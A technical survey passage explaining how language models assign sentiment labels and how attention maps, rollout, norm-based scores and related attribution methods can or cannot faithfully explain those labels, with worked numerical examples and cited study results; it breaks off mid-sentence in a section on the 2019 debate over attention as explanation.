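# Attention Maps and Token Attribution as Explanations of Sentiment Decisions by Large Language Models

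## How a language model labels a text positive or negative, and what an explanation of the label must do

Sentiment analysis automatically classifies texts by the opinion they express, usually as positive, negative or neutral. Firms use it on product reviews and customer messages, and social scientists use it on social media posts. Older programs look up each word in a list of positive and negative terms and add up the scores, so anyone can check why a text got its label. Language models, which are neural networks that learn from large collections of text, usually label more accurately, but they calculate the label using millions or billions of learned numbers instead of a list that people can check.

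Attention maps and token attribution are both meant to show why a model gave a text its label. Attention maps show the weights the model uses to combine words. Token attribution gives each word, or piece of a word, a score for its effect on the label. Both are usually presented as a heat map, with each word of the text coloured by its weight or score. How much a heat map can explain depends on how the model gets from the text to the label.

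### From the text to the label

Before a language model processes a sentence such as "The film is not good", a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model takes as input. Common words are usually one token each, so this sentence has five, but a rarer word such as "unwatchable" may be split into several. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in GPT-2 small). At this stage, "good" has the same embedding in "not good" as in "very good".

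Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which the model's layers update one after another. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has several units called heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a weighted mixture of content from the positions available to it. The weights, called attention weights, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, so the final vector at "good" is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added.

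This is how "not" comes to affect "good". In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) traced this in GPT-2 small with the sentence "I don't like you". Their measure of sentiment at the word "like" is positive in the early layers and negative in the later ones.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix of learned weights to get one number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the answer with the highest logit becomes the label. The position used and the set of possible answers differ between two kinds of model that the literature often mixes.

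### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted decoders

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder in which every position can draw on every other, to the left and to the right. A special classification token (CLS), which has no meaning of its own, stands at the front of each text. To build a sentiment classifier, developers add a small layer that takes the final vector at that token and has one output per label. They then fine-tune the whole model, which means training it further on labelled texts. The finished model can only assign those labels.

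The models behind today's chatbots are decoders, which predict the next token. Each position in a decoder can use information only from itself and earlier positions. To classify sentiment, the model needs no extra layer, only a prompt that makes the label the natural continuation. Tigges and colleagues put "Review Text:" before a sentence and "Review Sentiment:" after it, then compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative" at the final position. Prompts in applied work are much longer. The one in *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026), on crisis tweets, gives an ordered list of rules: a tweet that conveys harm or fear is negative even if it also reports facts, sarcasm counts only when the text makes it unambiguous, and "When unsure, choose neutral."

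An explanation must account for whether the model is an encoder or a decoder. When "not" comes before "good", an encoder can combine the two words at either position, but a decoder can combine them only at "good" or later, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A decoder's instructions are also part of its input, so they can affect the label. For example, the model may label a tweet neutral because it was instructed to do so when unsure, and a heat map that covers only the tweet omits that cause. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the label also depends on that text.

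Many papers with "large language model" in the title test fine-tuned encoders of the BERT type. Their findings do not carry over to a prompted decoder without further evidence, since the two kinds of model differ in size, training and the position from which the label comes. The two can also label the same texts very differently. *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria* (2026) compares several instruments on the same 400 messages. Claude Haiku, a prompted decoder, matched the human label on 86% of them, and FinBERT, an encoder fine-tuned for financial text, on 53.8%.

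Even that lower figure flatters FinBERT. About half of the messages in the corpus were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would do about as well. For this reason researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if both sides assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Claude Haiku reached 0.741 and FinBERT 0.079. Another encoder, trained on tweets, reached moderate agreement on the same messages, so the comparison does not show that encoders are poor at sentiment in general, but it does show that results depend heavily on which model a study examines. The human labels came from a single annotator, so the kappas measure agreement with one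 person's reading.

### The polarity margin

An explanation needs a definite quantity to explain. The label itself is too coarse: most small changes to a text leave it as it was, and a method that recorded only changes of label would give nearly every word a score of zero. Probability is finer but flattens out near its limits. The best choice for a two-way decision is the polarity margin, the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative":

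m = logit(positive) − logit(negative)

The model answers "positive" when the margin m is above zero and "negative" when it is below zero. The size of m shows how far the label is from changing. The margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio p(positive) / p(negative). In a decoder, this holds however much probability goes to other words in the vocabulary, because the two probabilities share a denominator that cancels out of the ratio. A prompt that raises both probabilities by the same factor therefore does not change the margin.

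The logarithm removes the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers and an added word raises the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.999. The change is barely visible on a chart of probabilities, but the margin rises from about 4.6 to 6.9, as much as it does when the probability goes from 0.5 to about 0.91.

Tigges and colleagues give a similar reason for using the measure, which they call the logit difference: it registers shifts in the model's behaviour that are too small to alter its accuracy. Where a prompt allows many continuations ("This movie is great", "This movie is terrible"), they take n positive and n negative words and average the differences:

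m = (1/n) Σ [logit(positive word i) − logit(negative word i)]

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector, so the margin is too. Its weights are the differences between the two logits' weights. Apart from a rescaling step, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much each part of the model contributed to the margin.

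If a third label, "neutral", is allowed and has the highest logit, the sign of m no longer gives the model's label. The quantity to explain is then the gap between the logit for "neutral" and the next-highest logit. Much of the research avoids this problem by using data with only two labels.

### Two collections of film reviews

Most of that data comes from film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) holds 10,662 one-sentence reviews, by Tigges and colleagues' count, and people have labelled every phrase in each sentence as well as the whole sentence. The phrase labels are especially useful for studying negation, since "good" and "not good" each have a human rating. SST-2 is the version with two labels, positive and negative. The second collection, IMDb, contains whole reviews from the film website of that name. Tigges and colleagues describe it as 25,000 labelled reviews, most of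 them several sentences long. An IMDb review can contain both praise for the actors and complaints about the plot, and its heat map may colour several hundred tokens, compared with perhaps twenty for an SST sentence.

Current models have little trouble with short film reviews. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), prompted models' labels matched human labels on 92.25% (gpt-5.4-mini) to 95.25% (glm-5.1) of the items, and most mismatches were on statements that contained both praise and criticism. Older and smaller models, which much of the work on explanation uses, do less well. Before testing Pythia-1.4b on SST phrases, Tigges and colleagues removed the 17% of examples that the model got wrong. That is reasonable for a study of how a model arrives at correct labels, but it leaves out the cases in which a user most wants an explanation.

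The collections are also so well known that a model may recognise them. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reproduces a reasoning trace from Qwen3.6-Plus, which had to label 2,000 short texts and report the more common label. In the trace, the model guesses that the texts come from SST "or a similar movie review dataset", expects a roughly even split, and then samples the items instead of counting them all. This is only one anecdote, and a trace may not accurately record the computation. Still, when a model relies partly on its memory of a benchmark, its answer depends on more than the words that a heat map would colour.

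### Disagreement over the right label

People often disagree about whether a text is positive or negative. Judging an explanation by whether it points to the words that make the text positive or negative assumes that there is one correct answer.

*A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a post by Himarsha Jayanetti on the blog of the WS-DL research group, describes a small study in which six people and three sentiment tools labelled 100 tweets about Site C in Khayelitsha, a township in South Africa. The study was part of a project on how safe residents feel there. Agreement among the six people was 0.385 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, which is only "fair" by the usual convention. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. Merging the labels into two categories raised agreement among the six to 0.454 for negative against the rest and 0.485 for positive against the rest.

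The tools differed in how well they agreed with the majority vote of the six people. RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder that its developers had fine-tuned on tweets, reached a kappa of 0.734, compared with 0.396 for VADER, which uses rules and a word list, and 0.368 for the TextBlob library. RoBERTa agreed with the majority better than any two of the people agreed with each other, but this does not make it a better judge than they were, because a majority vote cancels out much of each rater's idiosyncrasy. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reports a similar result for prompted models, whose sentiment scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 with ratings averaged over several annotators.

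A hundred tweets about one township are a narrow sample, and the topic probably made the task harder. A plain report of a robbery gives bad news in neutral words, and a rater has to decide whether that counts as negative. The crisis prompt in *Beyond What Is Visible* gives a rule for such cases. Agreement between people was higher in other studies. Annotators of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising reached a kappa of 0.73 in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026). For the sentiment of online comments, *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.779 for people and 0.860 for nine language models. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that a human reader would choose the same label.

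In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators reached an alpha of only 0.38 on whether a text expresses an evaluation at all. Annotators agreed more about topic in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), where trained pairs judged whether posts were relevant to subjects such as age or race, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.96.

Messerschmidt et al. (2026) looked at film reviews on which people and language models differ and found two main causes. One is context, since families may take "childish" as a recommendation while everybody else takes it as a warning. The other is complicated wording, such as sarcasm or double negation. Even a phrase as short as "light, cute and forgettable" can cause disagreement. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, the human annotator labelled it positive and glm-5.1 labelled it negative.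 A heat map with "forgettable" in the strongest colour may accurately explain the model's label, even if the annotator finds the explanation unconvincing. The map has to explain the label the model gave, whether or not that label is right.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can therefore succeed or fail separately on faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. Two invented cases show how much the two can differ.

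In the first example, suppose a model has learned to rely on numerical ratings. It gives the review "A dull, lifeless sequel. 2/10" a margin of −4.0, and the heat map colours "dull" and "lifeless" deep red. Deleting the two adjectives moves the margin only to −3.8, whereas changing "2/10" to "9/10" moves it to +2.5. The map is plausible, and nearly everyone would accept it, because it highlights the words that would lead a person to call the review negative. It is unfaithful because the model's label depends mainly on the rating.

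In the second, the review reads "It opened in February, and nobody I know regrets seeing it". The model labels it negative, and the map colours only the word "February". If most February releases in the training data had bad reviews, the model may have learned to associate the month with a negative label. If replacing "February" with "June" turns the label positive, the map is faithful, because it marks the word that drove the decision. It is also implausible, because a reader would suspect a fault in the tool. Of the two maps, this one is more useful to somebody who wants to find out what is wrong with the model.

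In "The film is not good", the words "not" and "good" have a joint effect, or interaction, that a display with one colour per token cannot show. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "The film is good" has a margin of +3.0, "The film is not good" has one of −2.5, and the fragment "The film is not" has one of −0.5. Adding "good" to the fragment lowers the margin by 2.0, so by this measure "good" should get a negative colour. That looks like a mistake, but a positive colour would misstate what the word does in this sentence.

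Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution from a research group that studies the inner workings of neural networks, adds that attribution identifies which parts of the input mattered but not how the model processed them. The notes also warn that a map highlighting sensible words may look convincing because of the method used to draw it. To check for this, they recommend replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and redrawing the map. If the map hardly changes, the original did not show what the model learned.

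## Attention maps: what they draw and how weights are combined across layers

An attention map requires no extra experiment, because the model already calculates the weights when it labels a text and the software only has to save and colour them. But an attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector from the corresponding position, and the map leaves these vectors out.

### From the formula to the map

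At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of learned numbers and gets three shorter vectors: the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query at one position with the key at every available position by taking dot products, which means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The values hold the content that the head will pass on. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind both BERT and GPT-2, puts the calculation in one line:

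Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √d_k offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with the length of the vectors. For a single position i, the formula amounts to two steps:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_u exp(q_i · k_u / √d_k)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The number α_ij is the attention weight that position i gives position j. If the scaled dot products for three positions are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

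An attention map plots the weights α_ij as a grid. Each row is a position that receives information, each column is a position that supplies it, and the weights in each row add up to 1. For the five tokens of "The film is not good", the grid has 25 cells. In a decoder, the ten cells where a position would receive information from a later one are always zero.

Every head in every layer has its own grid, so GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 maps for each text, and BERT-Large produces 384. For a 400-token film review, 144 maps contain about 23 million cells. A heat map with one colour per word shows a tiny selection of these. Its designer has to choose a layer, a head (or an average over heads) and a row. For a sentiment label, the natural row is the classification token's in BERT and the final token's in a prompted decoder. Other choices can colour the same review differently,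 even though the model is unchanged.

When the tokenizer splits a word, the weights of its pieces have to be combined. The usual rule, given in the University of Würzburg lecture notes *Explanations for attention-based models*, is to sum the weights going to the pieces and average the rows coming from them, which keeps each row adding up to 1. If "unwatchable" has three pieces with weights of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, the word gets 0.40.

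According to the same notes, an untrained model's map is nearly blank because random matrices produce dot products close to zero, which gives each of T tokens a weight of about 1/T. Any distinct pattern in a trained model's map therefore comes mostly from training. Attention maps should do well on the check with random weights that Bau Lab recommends, but passing it does not establish that the pattern affects the label.

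### BertViz and SAVIS

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool that draws attention weights at three scales. The attention-head view prints the text in two columns and joins the tokens with lines, using thicker lines for larger weights. The model view shows thumbnails of all heads in a table with one row per layer. The neuron view shows the individual entries of the queries and keys, so a researcher can see which of them produced a weight.

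Some heads have a simple pattern. In one GPT-2 head, most of each word's attention goes to the word before it, and in another it is spread about evenly over the earlier words. Vig also found a head that links pronouns to people. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", it connected "She" strongly with "nurse" and "He" more with "doctor", which suggests where the model might encode a gender bias. BertViz does not display the value vectors, which Vig left for future work, so a user can see where a head collects information but not what that information is.

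Attention maps that draw lines between tokens become unreadable for long documents. Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, therefore built SAVIS, which displays one dot per pair of sentences. The score for a pair is the largest weight between any token of one sentence and any token of the other, in any head and any layer. They chose the maximum over the average because heads specialise, and averaging can hide a strong signal from one of them. The drawback is that the score depends on a single weight, which is one of 57,600 for two sentences of 20 tokens in a model with 144 heads.

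Twenty participants tried SAVIS and its competitors on 100 public comments about a US environmental law and on 230 Amazon reviews, with 60 minutes for each set. A language model had rated every text 0 or 1 on four dimensions from public relations research: trust, satisfaction, commitment and control mutuality (whether each side accepts the other's influence). The participants looked for errors in the ratings and rewrote the prompt to correct them. Before they started, 77.5% of the ratings were correct for the comments and 82.5% for the reviews.

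| Tool | Errors found (comments / reviews) | Minutes to find an error | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.50% / 84.95% |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.25% / 83.70% |
| SAVIS and BertViz together | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.75% / 87.72% |
| Dodrio, another attention viewer | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.75% / 84.46% |
| No visualization | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.13% / 83.10% |

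People with any of the tools found several times as many errors as people without one. The tools differed much less from each other. On the reviews, SAVIS ended 1.25 percentage points ahead of BertViz, or about three reviews out of 230. In a separate case study on the Amazon reviews, public relations practitioners used SAVIS to trace a common error to reversed conditions, such as "I would have given 5 stars if...", which the model had mistaken for praise. After they reworded the conditions in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 90%.

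These results support using attention displays to help debug prompts. They are weaker evidence that the displays are faithful, because no group worked with a scrambled or invented map. A display that only made people go through the texts sentence by sentence might also have helped. None of the four ratings measures plain polarity, though satisfaction comes close.

### Why a weight has no sign

The softmax produces only positive weights, so an attention map does not show whether a word raises or lowers the polarity margin. That depends on the word's value vector, which the map does not include.

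Suppose a decoder has to label the text "not good", which follows a beginning-of-sequence token, and a single head determines the label. At the final position, the head gives the beginning token a weight of 0.70, "good" 0.20 and "not" 0.10. At full weight, their value vectors would change the margin by 0, +2 and −8, respectively.

| Token | Attention weight | Effect of value vector | Contribution to the margin |
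|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning token | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0.20 | +2 | +0.4 |
| "not" | 0.10 | −8 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to −0.4, so the label is negative. "Not" makes it negative, even though it has the lowest weight in the map. If the value vector of "not" had an effect of +8 instead, the margin would be +1.2 and the label would be positive. A reader who sees only the weights cannot tell these two cases apart, because the map is the same in both.

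Tools that colour attention green for positive and red for negative must therefore get the sign from somewhere else, such as a word list or the label itself. Neither shows what the head did with the word.

### Attention sinks

The weight of 0.70 on a token without meaning is realistic. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 405B went to the beginning-of-sequence token. A position that collects attention while supplying little content is called an attention sink. In the same model, about 80% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

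*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks, a term they coined. They wanted models to run more efficiently on long texts, so they discarded the oldest tokens from memory. Predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens were gone, but keeping four of them restored the model's performance.

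A common explanation for the large weights on the first token, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the softmax makes each row of weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The unused weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because it is available from every position. Barbero and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it puts its weight on the beginning token, whose value vector is the shortest of those they plotted. A large weight on such a short vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the head is effectively switched off.

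They argue that sinks also help the model as a whole. Every layer mixes information between positions, and after enough mixing the vectors become too similar to be useful. To test whether sinks slow this down, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. When they removed the beginning token, the change spread much further through the other positions. If sinks protect against over-mixing, they should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 family and the group's own training runs followed that pattern.

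Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace attention sinks to the averaging of value vectors. Later positions in a decoder average over many tokens, while the first position has only itself, so its vector has a different variance from the rest. Certain feed-forward units, which they call super neurons, then enlarge the difference. To support this account, they produced sinks at positions they chose, either by changing which tokens a position could average over or by increasing the variance of its vector.

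Researchers disagree about whether the attention sink holds information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* contrasts the view that the sink is a null position with the view that the model stores information there and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that influences the output. The answer matters to anyone who wants to remove the sink from an attention map, because a token that means nothing to a reader can still carry sentiment, as commas do in some models.

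In a raw attention map of a decoder, the attention sink takes up most of the colour scale. If the first token of a review has a weight of 0.80, the next 100 tokens share the remaining 0.20, an average of 0.002 each, and nearly all the words look blank. SAVIS can have the same problem, because a sentence that contains the sink will score high with almost every later sentence unless the software excludes that token.

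Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the other weights makes the map readable, but the map no longer shows how active the head was. In the worked example, rescaling raises "good" from 0.20 to 0.67 and "not" from 0.10 to 0.33. A head with 0.97 on the first token, 0.02 on "good" and 0.01 on "not" gives the same map after rescaling, although it puts only a tenth as much weight on the two words.

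### Weighting by the value vectors

Encoders have sinks too. In BERT they are mainly the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and punctuation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that much of this attention has little effect, and proposed a better measure. They rewrote a head's output as a sum with one term per token:

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

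Here f(x_j) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix W_O maps it back to the size of the residual stream. Their score for a token is the norm (length) of the whole term, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖.

On 992 sequences from Wikipedia, BERT's attention weights and the new scores differed greatly. The classification token, the separator and punctuation had large weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so large weights tended to occur with short vectors and the two cancelled. For ordinary words it was −0.06, close to no relation. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while frequency had almost no relation to the weight (0.06), so BERT discounts frequent words through the vectors rather than the weights.

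Kobayashi and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. In a system that translates German into English, attention should link each English word to the German word it translates. Links based on the norms matched human alignments more closely than links based on the weights.

In the worked example, the norm ranks the words correctly. If the value vectors contain only their effect on the margin, the scores are 0 for the beginning token, 0.4 for "good" and 0.8 for "not". But a norm has no sign, so both words get the same colour. Real value vectors also contain other information, such as grammar and topic, so a long vector may hardly affect the margin. To get a signed score, a researcher can multiply each term by the difference between the output weights for "positive" and "negative", ignoring the final rescaling step. This score covers only what the head adds directly to the final vector,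 not what later layers do with it.

### Rollout and flow

Above the first layer, the vector at "good" already contains information from "not", so a weight on that position reflects more than the word "good". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found that raw weights in a six-layer model were almost uniform above the third layer. They proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input.

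Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers. To account for the residual stream, Abnar and Zuidema mix the weights W, averaged over heads, in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for content that stays at its position:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout = A_L × ... × A_2 × A_1

For example, an encoder with two layers might process the two-token text "not good". In both layers, the attention weights from "not" are 0.5 to itself and 0.5 to "good", and the weights from "good" are 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix changes the row for "not" to 0.75 and 0.25, and the row for "good" to 0.30 and 0.70.

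Content from "not" can reach the position of "good" in the top layer along two paths. It can move to "good" in the first layer and stay there in the second (0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21), or stay at "not" in the first layer and move to "good" in the second (0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225). Rollout adds the two products, which gives "not" a weight of 0.435 and leaves 0.565 for "good".

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each input token to the top. The narrowest pipe limits what a path can carry. In the example, the two paths from "not" can carry 0.30 each, or 0.60 in total, and the two from "good" can carry 0.70 and 0.25, or 0.95 in total. Flow values need not add up to 1, and they take much longer to calculate than rollout values. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation for rollout grows with the square of the number of tokens and that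 for flow with the fourth power. Going from a 20-token sentence to a 400-token review therefore multiplies the computation by 400 for rollout and by 160,000 for flow. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, considers flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout and flow with a direct measure of each token's importance, the change in the probability of the correct answer when that token is replaced with an "unknown" token. The task was to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so most of the gain from rollout and flow comes from undoing the mixing in later layers.

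The benefit of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappears on sentiment. In a small BERT-type model fine-tuned on SST-2, all three correlated weakly with input gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each token. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2 on only 100 samples. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but these figures give little reason to trust rollout or flow on film reviews.

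Part of the reason may be that rollout omits parts of the model. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward parts among the omissions, and conclude that rollout scores are not faithful attributions of the complete model. Rollout also estimates contributions to the classification token regardless of which class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. A mixed film review therefore has only one rollout map, which cannot separate the reasons for "positive" from the reasons for "negative". Some later methods add gradients to link the scores to a label.

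Another difficulty is that combining weights across many layers can make the map's rows nearly identical. In the encoder example, the two-layer rows still differ, with 0.64 and 0.36 for "not" and 0.44 and 0.56 for "good". After twelve such layers, both rows are 0.55 and 0.45 to two decimal places. The map then shows which inputs receive weight overall and hardly depends on the position that produces the label. Biccari and colleagues show mathematically when such products end up with nearly identical rows. In their own models, which predict age from blood chemistry, the rows grew more alike with depth. They add that this convergence does not by itself show that the model has learned anything, since the multiplication alone can cause it.

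### The drift towards the first token in decoders

In a decoder, the rows converge on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so its row is always 1 and 0, while every other token can attend to it. Suppose "good" again gives "not" a weight of 0.6 in every layer. After mixing with the identity matrix, "good" keeps 0.7 of its share in each layer and passes 0.3 to "not", which can't pass any back.

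| Layers | Rollout on "not" | Rollout on "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If the second token gives the first the same weight w in each of L layers, multiplying the layers together leaves the second token with a weight of (1 − w/2)^L on itself, which shrinks as L grows. With w = 0.2, only about 3% is left after 32 layers. An attention sink speeds up the decline by making w large, but the decline also happens without one.

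*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that in a decoder consisting only of attention, the combined weights converge exponentially on the first token, whatever the words mean. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but does not prevent it.

Real decoders do use later words, so the drift must be at least partly an artefact of the method. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, locate the fault in the fixed half-and-half mixing. They replace it with a mixture that varies by layer:

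R = (1 − λ)I + λA

A is now the matrix of attention weights without the identity part, and λ is the attention branch's share, which they estimate from the strengths of the two branches as the model runs. In their analysis, where the weight ends up in an infinitely deep model depends on the sum of λ across all layers. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some weight. If it grows without limit, as it does when λ is fixed at one half, all the weight ends up on the first token.

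They compared the result with the measured influence of tokens at each position, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The distance between the two profiles was 0.62 for rollout without a residual part, about as large with the fixed mixture, and 0.09 with the adjusted mixture. The profiles are often U-shaped, with early and recent tokens influencing the output more than those in the middle. But they are averages over many texts, so they show how much a word's position matters, and a good fit does not mean that the method finds the decisive word in a particular review.

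Abnar and Zuidema had warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. They recommended correcting for the number of positions that can draw on each token, but they tested only models without the decoder's restriction. *AtMan*, which proposes a competing method, had to make its own adaptation of rollout for decoders and obtained poor results with it. On a set of reading questions, where the explanation should highlight the passage with the answer, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method.

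### GlobEnc and DecompX

GlobEnc and DecompX, two methods by Modarressi and colleagues, try to correct both the attention weights and the way they are combined across layers. GlobEnc replaces the raw weights with scores based on vector norms, then combines the layers by rollout. DecompX avoids rollout by splitting the vector at every position into one part per input token and carrying all the parts through every layer, including the feed-forward blocks. Because it keeps the vectors and not just their lengths, it can in principle give each token a signed effect on the margin at the final step.

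*FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts. It scored the tokens with a 110-million-parameter BERT model, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and had five larger models label the sentiment of the remaining text. With half of the tokens removed, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points using GlobEnc and by 8 to 33 points using DecompX.

OpenAI's o3-mini reached 95.7% accuracy on the complete texts, 93.2% on the half of the tokens that GlobEnc ranked highest, and about 89% on a random half. On the half that DecompX ranked highest, it reached only 64.1%, which is lower than on a random half and lower than the 69.6% it reached on the tokens DecompX ranked lowest. This is surprising because DecompX is the more complete of the two methods and had been more accurate in earlier tests.

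The experiment does not settle which method explains a model better, because the scores come from the small BERT model while the accuracy was measured on a different model, which may need other words. Raiyan and colleagues name this gap as a limitation and also warn that deleting low-scoring tokens can remove a negation, which may reverse the review's opinion. The high accuracy with random halves shows that many reviews are redundant, so a model can often find the right label without the particular words it used in the full text.

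### Models without a full matrix

All these methods assume that each layer has a complete grid of weights, but several newer designs do not produce one. With sliding-window or other sparse attention, each position uses only some of the earlier tokens, which leaves gaps in the grid. A gap means that the layer never compared the two tokens, not that it compared them and found little match. If the model itself selects which tokens to use, a map of the remaining weights does not explain that selection.

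A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token, so it produces no grid of weights comparing each token with all earlier ones. In the simplest version, the summary is S = Σ_j k_jᵀv_j, and the output for a query is qS, which equals Σ_j (q · k_j)v_j. A researcher could calculate the products q · k_j afterwards, but without a softmax they need not add up to 1 and some may be negative. In "delta" versions, a new token can also overwrite part of what the summary holds from earlier tokens, so the new token's effect is not a separate term in a sum.

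*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a hybrid design with three linear layers for every layer of full attention. BertViz could draw the full layers, but rollout would lack three of every four matrices it has to multiply. The full layers also have a gate that can reduce a head's output to nothing, which removes the need for a sink. But the gate creates a new way to misread the map, because the weights in a row still add up to 1 when the gate is closed and the head contributes nothing to the label.

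## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a decision

In 2019 several groups tested whether attention maps show why a classifier chose its label, and they reached conflicting conclusions. Most of their models were simpler than BERT or GPT-2. A recurrent network, usually a BiLSTM, processed the text one word at a time, updating a vector at each word. A BiLSTM does this in both directions, so each word's vector also contains information from the words around it. A single attention layer then gave each position a weight, and a small classifier chose the label from the weighted average of the vectors.

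Such a model has only one row of weights per text, so nobody has to choose a layer or a head. With two labels and a linear classifier, the polarity margin is also easy to write down, apart from a constant:

m = Σ_j α_j c_j

Here α_j is the weight on position j, and c_j is the margin the text would have if that position had all the weight. An attention map shows α_j but not c_j.

### Different weights, same prediction

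In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs on several datasets, including SST and IMDb. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a label, the weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. The measures they used were the gradient (the output's sensitivity to each word) and leave-one-out (the change in the output after deleting a word). They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

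| Comparison with attention weights | SST (negative / positive) | IMDb (negative / positive) |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, gradient | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.43 |
| BiLSTM, leave-one-out | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.34 / 0.34 |
| No recurrent network, gradient | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.68 |

A tau of 0.35 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either did with attention; their tau was higher by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Agreement with attention was much higher for the model in the last row of the table, where each vector contains only its own word, so much of the mismatch probably comes from the recurrent network mixing information between words.

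The formula for the margin shows what the map misses. If x_t is one of the numbers in the embedding of word t, then

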